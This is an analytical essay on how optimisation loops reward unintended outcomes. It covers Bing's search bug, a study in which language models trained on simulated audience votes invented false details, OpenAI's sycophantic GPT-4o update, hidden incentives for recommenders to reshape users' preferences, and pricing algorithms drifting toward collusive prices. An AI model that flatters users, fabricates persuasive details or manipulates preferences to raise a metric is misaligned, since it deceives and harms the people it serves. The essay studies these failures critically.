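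### A bug in Bing

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing gave some users very poor search results, a clearer loss of quality than a sadder headline. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user then rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. The company's two main long-term goals for Bing were its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so by these metrics the bug looked like a major success. By comparison, only about a third of the ideas Microsoft deliberately tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

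The explanation is simple enough. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. To find a metric that would not reward this, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session),

where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users in each group of an experiment is fixed by the design. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More queries per session is often a bad sign, since it may mean that people had to try several times, although fewer can mean that they gave up. Total queries mix all of these together, so a rule that selects for total queries also selects for failed searches. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key component of its criterion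 for judging experiments.

The paper's claim that the gains would not have lasted rests on an analogy with a shop that raises its prices and gradually loses its customers. The team did not keep the bug running to find out, and it acknowledges that a controlled experiment can't test its assumption that a better service attracts more users. But the bug clearly harmed search quality and raised the metrics. A platform that used queries or revenue as its metric, and had nobody to investigate surprising results, would have adopted the bug.

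### Language models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a loop feeds its winners back into whatever produces the next variants, which the Upworthy and Bing examples don't show. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, a model wrote two versions. Another language model then played 20 people with different personal descriptions, who each said which version they preferred and why. The researchers trained the original model on the version the majority chose. In a second method, "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

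The trained models then competed for votes against their untrained originals on new material. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of the votes in sales and Qwen won 57.5% in social media, the highest share in the experiment. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked all the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

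| What the check looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

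Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The audience couldn't check such details and had no reason to prefer false ones to true ones. It preferred vivid, specific messages, and invented details can make a message more specific.

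The percentages in the paper's summary make the effects seem larger than the table does. The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

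Llama's posts are the exception, because they won more votes after training and contained less disinformation. That fits correlated response, in which the direction of change in an unselected trait depends on which variants compete. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen and ended up close to it, which may mean that the audience preferred a moderate level of embellishment, or may mean nothing. Qwen's sales pitches are harder to explain by correlated response. Training on only the preferred versions gained Qwen less than a tenth of a point, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the rise in harmful content may therefore come from the extra training itself, and training a model on randomly chosen versions would show how much.

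The simulated audience is the other weak point. El and Zou tested it in one case by showing people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, at least for sales. The simulation doesn't show whether real customers would keep rewarding pitches that turned out to be false, because a simulated customer never receives the product.

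### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

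In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the balance between them shapes the model's behavior.

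The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

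The candidate model then went through the usual review. Automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests for deployment measured sycophancy. In small A/B tests, which measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new model. The only concerns came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though by OpenAI's account they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

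OpenAI launched the update because of its good test results and the signals from users, despite a few people's concerns about the model's behaviour. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the standing instructions included in every conversation to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

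The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

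The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they measured whether users were pleased, and the training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. If agreeable answers earn approval in the inner loop, they also earn it in the outer loop, so the favourable result was not independent evidence that the model had improved. The vibe checks were the only part of the review that added a different judgment, and the company overrode them.

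Later reporting differs from the company's account. It suggests that OpenAI's problem was not simply a missing measurement of sycophancy, because its own specialists had warned of the problem before the launch and OpenAI gave more weight to the metric. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the version that staff knew as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

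The Decoder also reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success. These are close to sessions per user, which Bing adopted as the safer metric. That metric makes sense for a search engine, since people who have a choice come back to one that finds things. People may come back to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because it flatters them. So a metric that corrects a problem in one product can produce the same kind of problem in another.

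OpenAI had also relied on user signals before the April update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Wall Street Journal*, December 2025), as quoted in reading notes by ziyunli, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. Insiders called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily with it did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because users liked the results, despite warnings from some staff.

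### If people chose the metric and reversed the result

One might object that the episode is an ordinary case of a company making a mistake and correcting it, and has little to do with loops whose parts are not agents. People at OpenAI chose the reward signals, read the test results, overrode the testers and launched the model. People also noticed the bad result within three days and reversed the launch.

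That seems right as an account of who was responsible. It also shows that operators can be an effective part of the system. If they reliably undo a shift toward flattery, the system does not settle there, even if flattery earns more reward. But the people who chose the metric did not choose everything that correlates with it. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted a sycophantic model, just as nobody at Bing wanted bad search results. What else changed depended on how other traits covaried with the metric among the variants.

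The reversal was also quick partly because the April update changed a very prominent product all at once, and users could compare the new version with the one they had talked to the week before. Correction took longer in other cases. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and, with it, revenue. Upworthy's style of headline spread to other publishers before one of its founders apologized in March 2015 for having "kind of" broken the internet. Facebook did not announce until 2016 that it had made such headlines less visible, according to Matias and colleagues.

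OpenAI's rollback of the April update undid only the latest step. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that the company's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update cannot have caused those conversations, so restoring the previous version would not necessarily have ended them. Roytburg (2025) reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August, users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back. Users still had the preferences that had shaped the model, even though OpenAI no longer wanted all of their effects.

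The owner of the notification loop would have less to notice, because its texts change by one small edit at a time, and in almost four rounds out of ten the winner is better for readers than the average of its competitors. An editor who compared each week's template with the previous week's might go a year without finding a change that needed reversing. She would do better to compare the current template with the original.

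## Outcomes that no component is set to seek

Comparing the current template with the original would show the editor how much the texts had changed, but it wouldn't show any change in the readers. After a year of teasers, some people have left the app, and many of those who stayed have got used to opening a notification just to find out what it is about. Both changes raise the open rate.

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system's outputs change its future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) and described two forms. The mix of users can change, as when inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones. The same users can also come to want different things, since people tend to find a false story more believable after they have seen it once. Some shifts are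 welcome, as when a collision warning leads a driver to avoid the predicted crash. But a recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate either because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict, and the accuracy score is the same in both cases. Goodhart's law applies here too, except that the people who supply the measurements change along with the variants.

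### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it shows the behaviour.

If some types of reader are easier to predict than others, any recommender that operators judge by accuracy has an incentive to drive away the readers who are harder to predict. The incentive stays hidden if training only corrects the recommender's error on the current reader, because such training doesn't connect today's article with who visits next week. Even when training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles do so,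 or because better predictions are an easier way to raise accuracy.

Engineers often hide incentives of this kind without meaning to, for instance by training a model offline on old logs. Changing the training procedure can then reveal an incentive to the learner, even if the metric stays the same. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a learner that doesn't act on the incentive may just be too weak to do so. The researchers therefore built tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would almost certainly act on it.

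### A game against one's own last move

In the main test, a learner repeatedly chooses between "cooperate" and "defect", and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its own previous move takes the place of the other player's. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

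Cooperation counts as failure here because it represents changing the world now to score better later. The researchers set the learners' discount factor to zero, so that training adjusted each learner only to its immediate reward. Learners trained only this way almost always learned to defect, as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, a method for tuning models. Many learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of steps, the outer loop ranks them by their latest reward, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Nothing in this procedure adds up rewards over time, yet learners in large populations often came to cooperate.

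The inner loop nudges every learner toward defecting. But when the outer loop compares learners, one that has cooperated for a while scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −1/2, so the outer loop keeps copying the learners that the inner loop has changed least. With populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, the effect appeared only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. A large population is more likely to include an unusually steady cooperator, and a short interval lets the outer loop copy it more often.

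A separate test used prediction instead of a game. The learner guesses two numbers that vary around zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next error. Ordinary training passed this test as well, but population-based training with large populations often failed it.

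### Cooperation at an interval of one

Cooperation also appeared at an interval of 1, when the outer loop compared learners after every step and its time horizon was no longer than theirs. Cooperation therefore does not require the outer loop to work on a longer time scale than the inner one.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation between a learner's successive actions is another cause. Learners mostly repeat their previous action, so one that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago and is now receiving the reward for that. The outer loop attributes this reward to the learner's current behaviour.

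The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0, with no inner loop. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. On the next step the second learner scores 1/2, but the original defector drops to −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step. The outer loop then copies the second learner over the original defector, which changes nothing because both already defect. If we continue the example under the same rules, both defectors score −1/2 on the next step while the cooperators score 0, and copies of cooperators replace both defectors within a few more steps.

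Two control experiments separated the explanations. In one, the outer loop adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only at intervals longer than 1. The other had no outer loop, only a learner that kept an average of the reward each action had brought and usually took the action with the higher average. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Since it rarely changed its behaviour, its average for cooperating came largely from the 0 in the table and its average for defecting largely from the −1/2. This result needed a contrived start, with one bad memory of defecting planted in the learner and the opening state fixed as "cooperate". Without these, the learner always came to defect. Correlation can evidently produce the effect by itself, but perhaps not easily.

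### A toy news recommender

The same paper simulates a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more interested in the kind of article that was on top, and the more they like that kind, the more likely they become to return. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

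Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. When the researchers compared learners of equal accuracy, those trained with the outer loop showed more shift than those trained the ordinary way if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That may be right, but a narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift and not just a condition for it.

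The simulated environment had the drift built in, so the finding is only the difference that the outer loop made. That difference held up as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Unlike real readers, the simulated users never tire of a subject. The experiment shows that an outer loop can speed up such a shift, but not by how much in a deployed recommender.

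As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner, so the one that cooperated gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. In the simple tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and an interval of 1 it still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift. The audiences grow apart, so behaviour that suits one may not suit the next. Swapping without the outer loop mainly made learning worse.

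### What an A/B test rewards

Applying Krueger and colleagues' result to the notification loop is an inference, because they did not study A/B tests. The test platform is an outer loop with a seven-day interval. Readers stay in the same half, or arm, of the test throughout, so if a wording changes them on Monday, what they do on Thursday counts toward that wording's result.

Suppose a teaser starts 1% behind the old wording in daily opens, but readers get into the habit of tapping, and the difference moves one point a day in the teaser's favor. On the seventh day it is 5% ahead, and over the week it averages 2% ahead, about as much as the nameless template gained in its own test. The platform's test does not separate a text that readers like better from one that has changed what readers do. The teaser would have lost a one-day test and tied in a three-day test. Operators often lengthen a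 test to catch delayed harm, but a longer test also gives changes in readers' habits more time to raise opens.

An A/B test rewards a wording only for changes in users that appear before the test ends and stay within one arm. A habit that takes six months to form adds nothing to a wording's result in a seven-day test, though it may still form as a side effect. Changes that reach both arms cancel out. For example, the nightly refit uses logs from all users, so any improvement in the ranker that comes from a new wording helps the old wording just as much.

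A contest between two templates could exert much of this pressure, even though Krueger's learners needed large populations. In the learners' game, cooperation had to survive an inner loop that kept pushing every learner away from it. The notification loop has no comparable opposing push, because the nightly refit changes the ranker but not the templates, so a small advantage could accumulate over many tests.

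The operator could copy context swapping by reassigning every user to a wording each day. Readers who had acquired a habit from the teaser would then open more of both wordings, so the habit would give the teaser no advantage in the test. But readers whom the teaser had slowly annoyed would also open less of both, so their annoyance would no longer lower the teaser's relative score. Sending both arms the same texts for a week after the test is a better way to find out whether readers have changed. If the teaser's former readers still open more, the difference must lie in the readers.

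### When the learner itself looks ahead

Some recommenders don't need an outer loop for this, because their designers train them to maximize long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared such a recommender with a short-sighted one on simulated users. The simulation represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users with preferences near certain directions chose more predictably, and a recommender could get more engagement from them.

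The long-horizon recommender drove most users toward one spot and collected 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. By users' initial preferences, however, the items they chose were worth −0.08 under the long-horizon recommender and 1.99 under the short-sighted one. When the researchers added terms to the objective that rewarded matching users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, a long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences.

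The source of the shift is fairly clear in this case, since engineers set one component to maximize long-run engagement and moving the users was a way to get it. But the short-sighted recommender also moved users toward the same point, though less strongly. A learner with no incentive to change people can still change them, because it also has no incentive to leave them unchanged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. They noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

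### Pricing bandits that ignore each other

An outcome that nobody set as a target can also arise between loops with different owners, if the results of each depend on what the others do. The best-studied case is pricing. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing sellers that each let a bandit algorithm choose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. A seller's sales, on an arbitrary scale, are

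0.48 − 0.9 × (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price),

and production costs nothing. If both sellers knew this formula and each set its best price given the other's, both would charge $0.40, the competitive price. If they acted together as a monopoly, both would charge $0.80 and earn a third more.

The algorithms have no information about the formula or the rival. In its basic form, each one scores every price by adding √(2 ln t/n) to the average profit at that price so far, where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. It then picks the price with the highest score. The added term favours prices with few trials, and a real monopolist using this method is sure to find the best price eventually. When there is a rival, changes in the rival's price look like noise in the profits.

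The result depended on how much other noise there was. After two million rounds, the median price was $0.47 in the noisiest market, which was not statistically distinguishable from the competitive price, and $0.75 in the quietest. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations at the noisiest setting and in 69% at the quietest.

An online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explains why it matters that the prices move together, using the example of sellers that fit a straight line to past sales. A seller that raises its price by 10 cents loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival's price happens to rise by 10 cents at the same time, the seller regains 0.06 units and records a loss of only 0.03. It therefore concludes that customers are a third as sensitive to its price as they really are, and calculates a best price of 0.48/(2 ×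 0.3), or $0.80. If the two prices vary independently, the seller records the full loss and arrives at $0.40, although it still ignores its rival.

Hansen and colleagues prove that independent algorithms run the same experiments at the same time in a simplified case with two prices and no noise. If the prices are $0.40 and $0.80, the lower one earns more whatever the rival charges: 0.24 against 0.192 if the rival charges $0.80, and 0.144 against 0 if the rival charges $0.40. Each algorithm tries both prices once in the first two rounds. If they start with the same price, both record 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they start with opposite prices, both record 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low one. Their records are identical in either case, and because they follow the same rule, they choose the same price in round three and every round after that. From then on,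 each experiment compares both algorithms charging the high price with both charging the low one. The high price earns more in that comparison, so the share of rounds at the low price shrinks toward zero.

This resembles Krueger's game at an interval of one, where a learner mostly experienced cooperation right after it had cooperated. Here, a seller mostly experiences a high price when its rival's price is also high. In both cases, the data almost never show the effect of a one-sided change.

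Noise breaks the pattern because it makes the two sellers' records differ. Randomness in the algorithms also breaks it. When both sellers used a method that picked a random price 1% of the time, prices stayed at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. When one seller instead matched the other's price in real time, prices ranged from $0.65 to $0.80.

At the lowest noise level, each seller earned only about 81% of what it could have earned by responding optimally to its rival's prices. A manager who tried a large price cut for a while would probably notice the higher profit, which is one reason to doubt that the pattern would last in a real company. The simulated sellers are also identical, change prices at the same moment and face constant demand. If a round lasted 15 minutes, two million rounds would take 57 years, though the proof suggests that prices can start moving together almost immediately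 when there is very little noise.

Hansen and colleagues also looked at Amazon prices for 830 products from 2014 and 2015. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices tended to be close to either 0 or 1, much as in the simulations. Products with steadier demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, had higher correlations and higher prices relative to other sellers. But the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms or product costs, and they do not claim that their mechanism explains the pattern. Two sellers with the same supplier might well change their prices together anyway.

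### Learners that respond to a rival's price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated pairs of sellers that observe the prices both charged in the previous round. Each seller's algorithm uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The sellers reached high prices, with profits between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

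The strategies behind these prices punished defection, although nobody had programmed them to. After one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Each learner's strategy was also close to the best response to the other's. In a representative set of 1,000 runs, about half ended in an exact equilibrium, and a learner missed out on average on only 0.2% of the profit available to it, compared with almost a fifth for Hansen's bandits. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that rest on rewards and punishments, and mention "collusion by mistake" as a name for what can happen when pricing programs disregard their competitors.

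The component also differs. A Q-learning table contains an estimate of what happens to profits after a price cut, so the learner represents at least part of what keeps prices high. The gain also depends on the learner's foresight. It fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 when the researchers reduced the weight on future profits to about a third, though it rose again slightly at still lower weights. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from the coarse grid of prices. Krueger's results suggest that making the learners short-sighted may not be enough if a company also runs an outer loop that keeps whichever settings earn the most, but neither paper tests that.

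Learning was slow in these simulations. With mid-range settings, behaviour took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence came from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, put the average increase at roughly 15% in a 2023 article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. In two- or three-station markets where every station had adopted the software, they put it at almost 40%.

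The researchers did not know which stations had the software, so they inferred it from prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about a fifth of stations. Because adopters may differ from other stations, they relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, assuming that headquarters often help with new technology.

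The pattern across markets is the strongest evidence. If the software only estimated demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors. After every station in a market adopted the software, stations were more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase. This behavior is closer to that of Calvano's learners than to that of Hansen's bandits. The vendors say that their software takes in competitors' prices and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

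It is unclear whether these were separate loops. The researchers could not observe which product each station used, and if all the stations in a town bought the same one, the software might have coordinated them through shared data. A station that changed its pricing habits for some other reason could also have been misclassified as an adopter. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

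### Newer work on sellers that ignore their rivals

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine when sellers that ignore their rivals end up with high prices, and they disagree about how closely the sellers' behavior must be linked. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), Light and Wang found that the sellers' experiments had to be correlated, while Yang and colleagues found that sellers had to imitate each other's prices. Without such a link, independent price changes led back to the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites a result that sellers who ignore their rivals still reach the competitive price if they get partial feedback about prices. It also cites Cao and Hu's finding that a shared AI model can keep prices high, in which case the correlation comes from the shared model.

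*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* reports that prices can end up above the competitive level without an explicit link between sellers. The sellers first set prices at random, independently of each other. Each then estimates demand as if it had no competitors and charges the price that looks best. Their prices become correlated during this later stage, as each seller acts on its estimates. This goes further than Hansen's result, in which two copies of a deterministic rule became synchronized at the start, but enough randomness prevented this.

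Researchers now distinguish high prices from collusion more carefully. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as a narrower case of anticompetitive pricing by algorithms, in which the behaviour of several firms jointly keeps prices up. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ. Brown and MacKay, whose work *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) discusses, recommend prohibiting algorithms that set prices in response to competitors' prices. This ban would cover Calvano's learners and, if the vendors describe it correctly, the petrol stations' software. It would not affect Hansen's bandits, which never use a competitor's price. Requiring every seller to set an occasional random price would have kept those bandits competitive, but the newer result suggests that random prices may not help if sellers stop using them after an initial period.

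## Loops in which language models write the variants

The generator in the notification loop picks its edits from a list at random, without using earlier test results. This is blind variation, which produces candidates without regard to how well they are likely to do. Informed variation produces candidates that are expected to win, as when an editor leaves out a name because she thinks readers will tap to find out who it was, or when a language model proposes a change after reading the results of the last hundred tests. Several internet companies now run loops in which language models propose the variants, and in some of these loops the models also choose what to test on users.

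Blind variation can still favor some changes over others, for instance if the list of edits can drop facts but not add them. It is blind because this bias is unrelated to which texts people open.

### Changes that only work together

Informed variation speeds up a loop because more of the variants are improvements. If one in twenty blind edits raises opens, compared with one in five informed edits, informed variation cuts the average number of tests per improvement from twenty to five.

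A language model can also reach variants that small random changes would miss. Suppose that turning a notification into a question reduces opens by 1%, and so does cutting it to four words, but a four-word question increases them by 3%. A generator that makes one edit at a time never reaches the four-word question, because the test platform rejects both intermediate steps. If it made two edits at a time from a list of 40, there would be 780 possible pairs, and at twelve copies a week the right pair would take about 65 weeks to turn up. A language model that has learned that short questions do well elsewhere can try one in the first week. Picking the right pair out of 780 takes 9.6 bits of information, as much as 34 tests between two random variants provide, and the model supplies it before any variant is shown to users.

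### YouTube's self-evolving recommender

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a loop at YouTube in which Google's Gemini models propose, code and test changes to the models that rank videos. The paper sets out the task on two levels, which correspond to an inner and an outer loop. On the lower level, ordinary training finds the weights θ that minimize a prediction error L:

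θ*(Φ) = arg min L(D; θ, Φ),

where D is the data from user logs and Φ is the configuration. The configuration includes the training algorithm, the structure of the network and the reward definition, a formula that turns what a user did into the number the model learns to predict. On the upper level, the system looks for the best configuration:

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

Here M stands for the company's "north star" metrics, which only live tests can measure, and the condition on G limits quantities such as the resources used in training. Improvement at the lower level can make results at the upper level worse, because a model can get very good at predicting a badly chosen reward and serve viewers worse. Engineers used to do the upper-level search by hand.

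One of the language models' two roles is the offline agent, which runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results. Each proposal contains a change and a short explanation of why it might help. A single prompt covering the whole codebase led to invented details, so the developers split the role into three "personas", one each for the training algorithm, the network structure and the reward, with separate instructions and tools. A typical proposal changes about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long.

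The online agent runs once a day. It ranks all candidates so far by their predicted performance on the north star metrics and puts the top few into live experiments. If a candidate drops out of the top group, the agent ends its experiment and frees the traffic. The guardrail in the agent's published prompt is an instruction to keep the rise in a certain metric within 1%. A language model has to take this instruction into account when ranking, whereas the notification loop's guardrail is a threshold in code.

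Both agents read and add to an experiment journal, which holds every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. Because the journal stores changes instead of complete files, about a hundred past experiments fit into each prompt. The offline agent can see when a type of change has scored well offline and then failed with real viewers, and try something else.

The reward persona rewrites the reward used to train the ranking model. It queries the user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer than unshared ones, then writes a new reward formula and has a model trained on it. Prediction error can't show whether the new formula is better, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction. The persona therefore uses a separate score, such as how well the model's predictions match which videos get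 long watches. One of its formulas added a factor for whether the user is actively engaging with the site, and it beat the engineers' version in live tests. A pattern in the logs can easily be a case of causal Goodhart, since people may share the videos they would have watched to the end anyway. Live tests guard against this only for the metrics they measure.

The system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run 1 to 10. On average, its launched changes did better than 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on a YouTube-wide metric, and better than 73% on a local metric for the part of the site being changed. Most individual gains were tiny. Seven changes to one part of the site moved the YouTube-wide metric by −0.02% to +0.06% and the local metric by +0.06% to +0.21%. The largest gain was 1.10% on a local metric, from a new network structure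 elsewhere on the site.

The 64% and 73% figures compare only launches. The loop had at least ten times as many experiments to choose from, so its launches could do better even if its average idea were worse than an engineer's. Part of any winner's measured gain is also due to luck.

According to Wang and colleagues, engineers now only have to give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the final metrics. People also chose the north star metrics, which no persona can rewrite.

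### What the writer's knowledge adds

The YouTube team also measured how much the journal helps. In six runs of 70 ideas each, the model tried to improve the training algorithm, and the team measured the resulting error in standard deviations from the average, so lower is better. The model scored −0.84 with the full journal sorted from best to worst, −0.72 with only the five best past results, 0.11 with only the single best, and 1.05 with no history. The intervals are wide, but those for the full journal and for no history are far apart. The model still knew what textbooks recommend when it had no journal, so its variation was not blind even then. A smaller Gemini model with the full journal scored 0.85, so the journal doesn't help much if the model can't draw the right lessons from it.

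Informed variation can also be limited to small changes. Without explicit instructions to explore, YouTube's offline agent tended to propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found a similar tendency in newer models. It gave coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, twelve hours to improve each of six published recommendation algorithms. The agents raised test scores by 16.1% on average. But of their 4,425 experiments, 91.7% were engineering adjustments, mostly averaging several models or tuning numerical settings, and only 8.3% changed the features, the architecture or the objective. Another language model classified the experiments, and counting experiments gives a lot of weight to those that need little computation, such as averaging existing models.

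In a follow-up with one agent, scores improved by less than 1% on average when it was asked to brainstorm eight ideas and pursue the best two or three. Giving it a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries improved them by 14%. The agent used a fairly light model, so stronger models may depend less on outside ideas. Still, the results from Tian and colleagues give some reason to think that these loops mostly search close to what they already have, but much more efficiently than random edits would.

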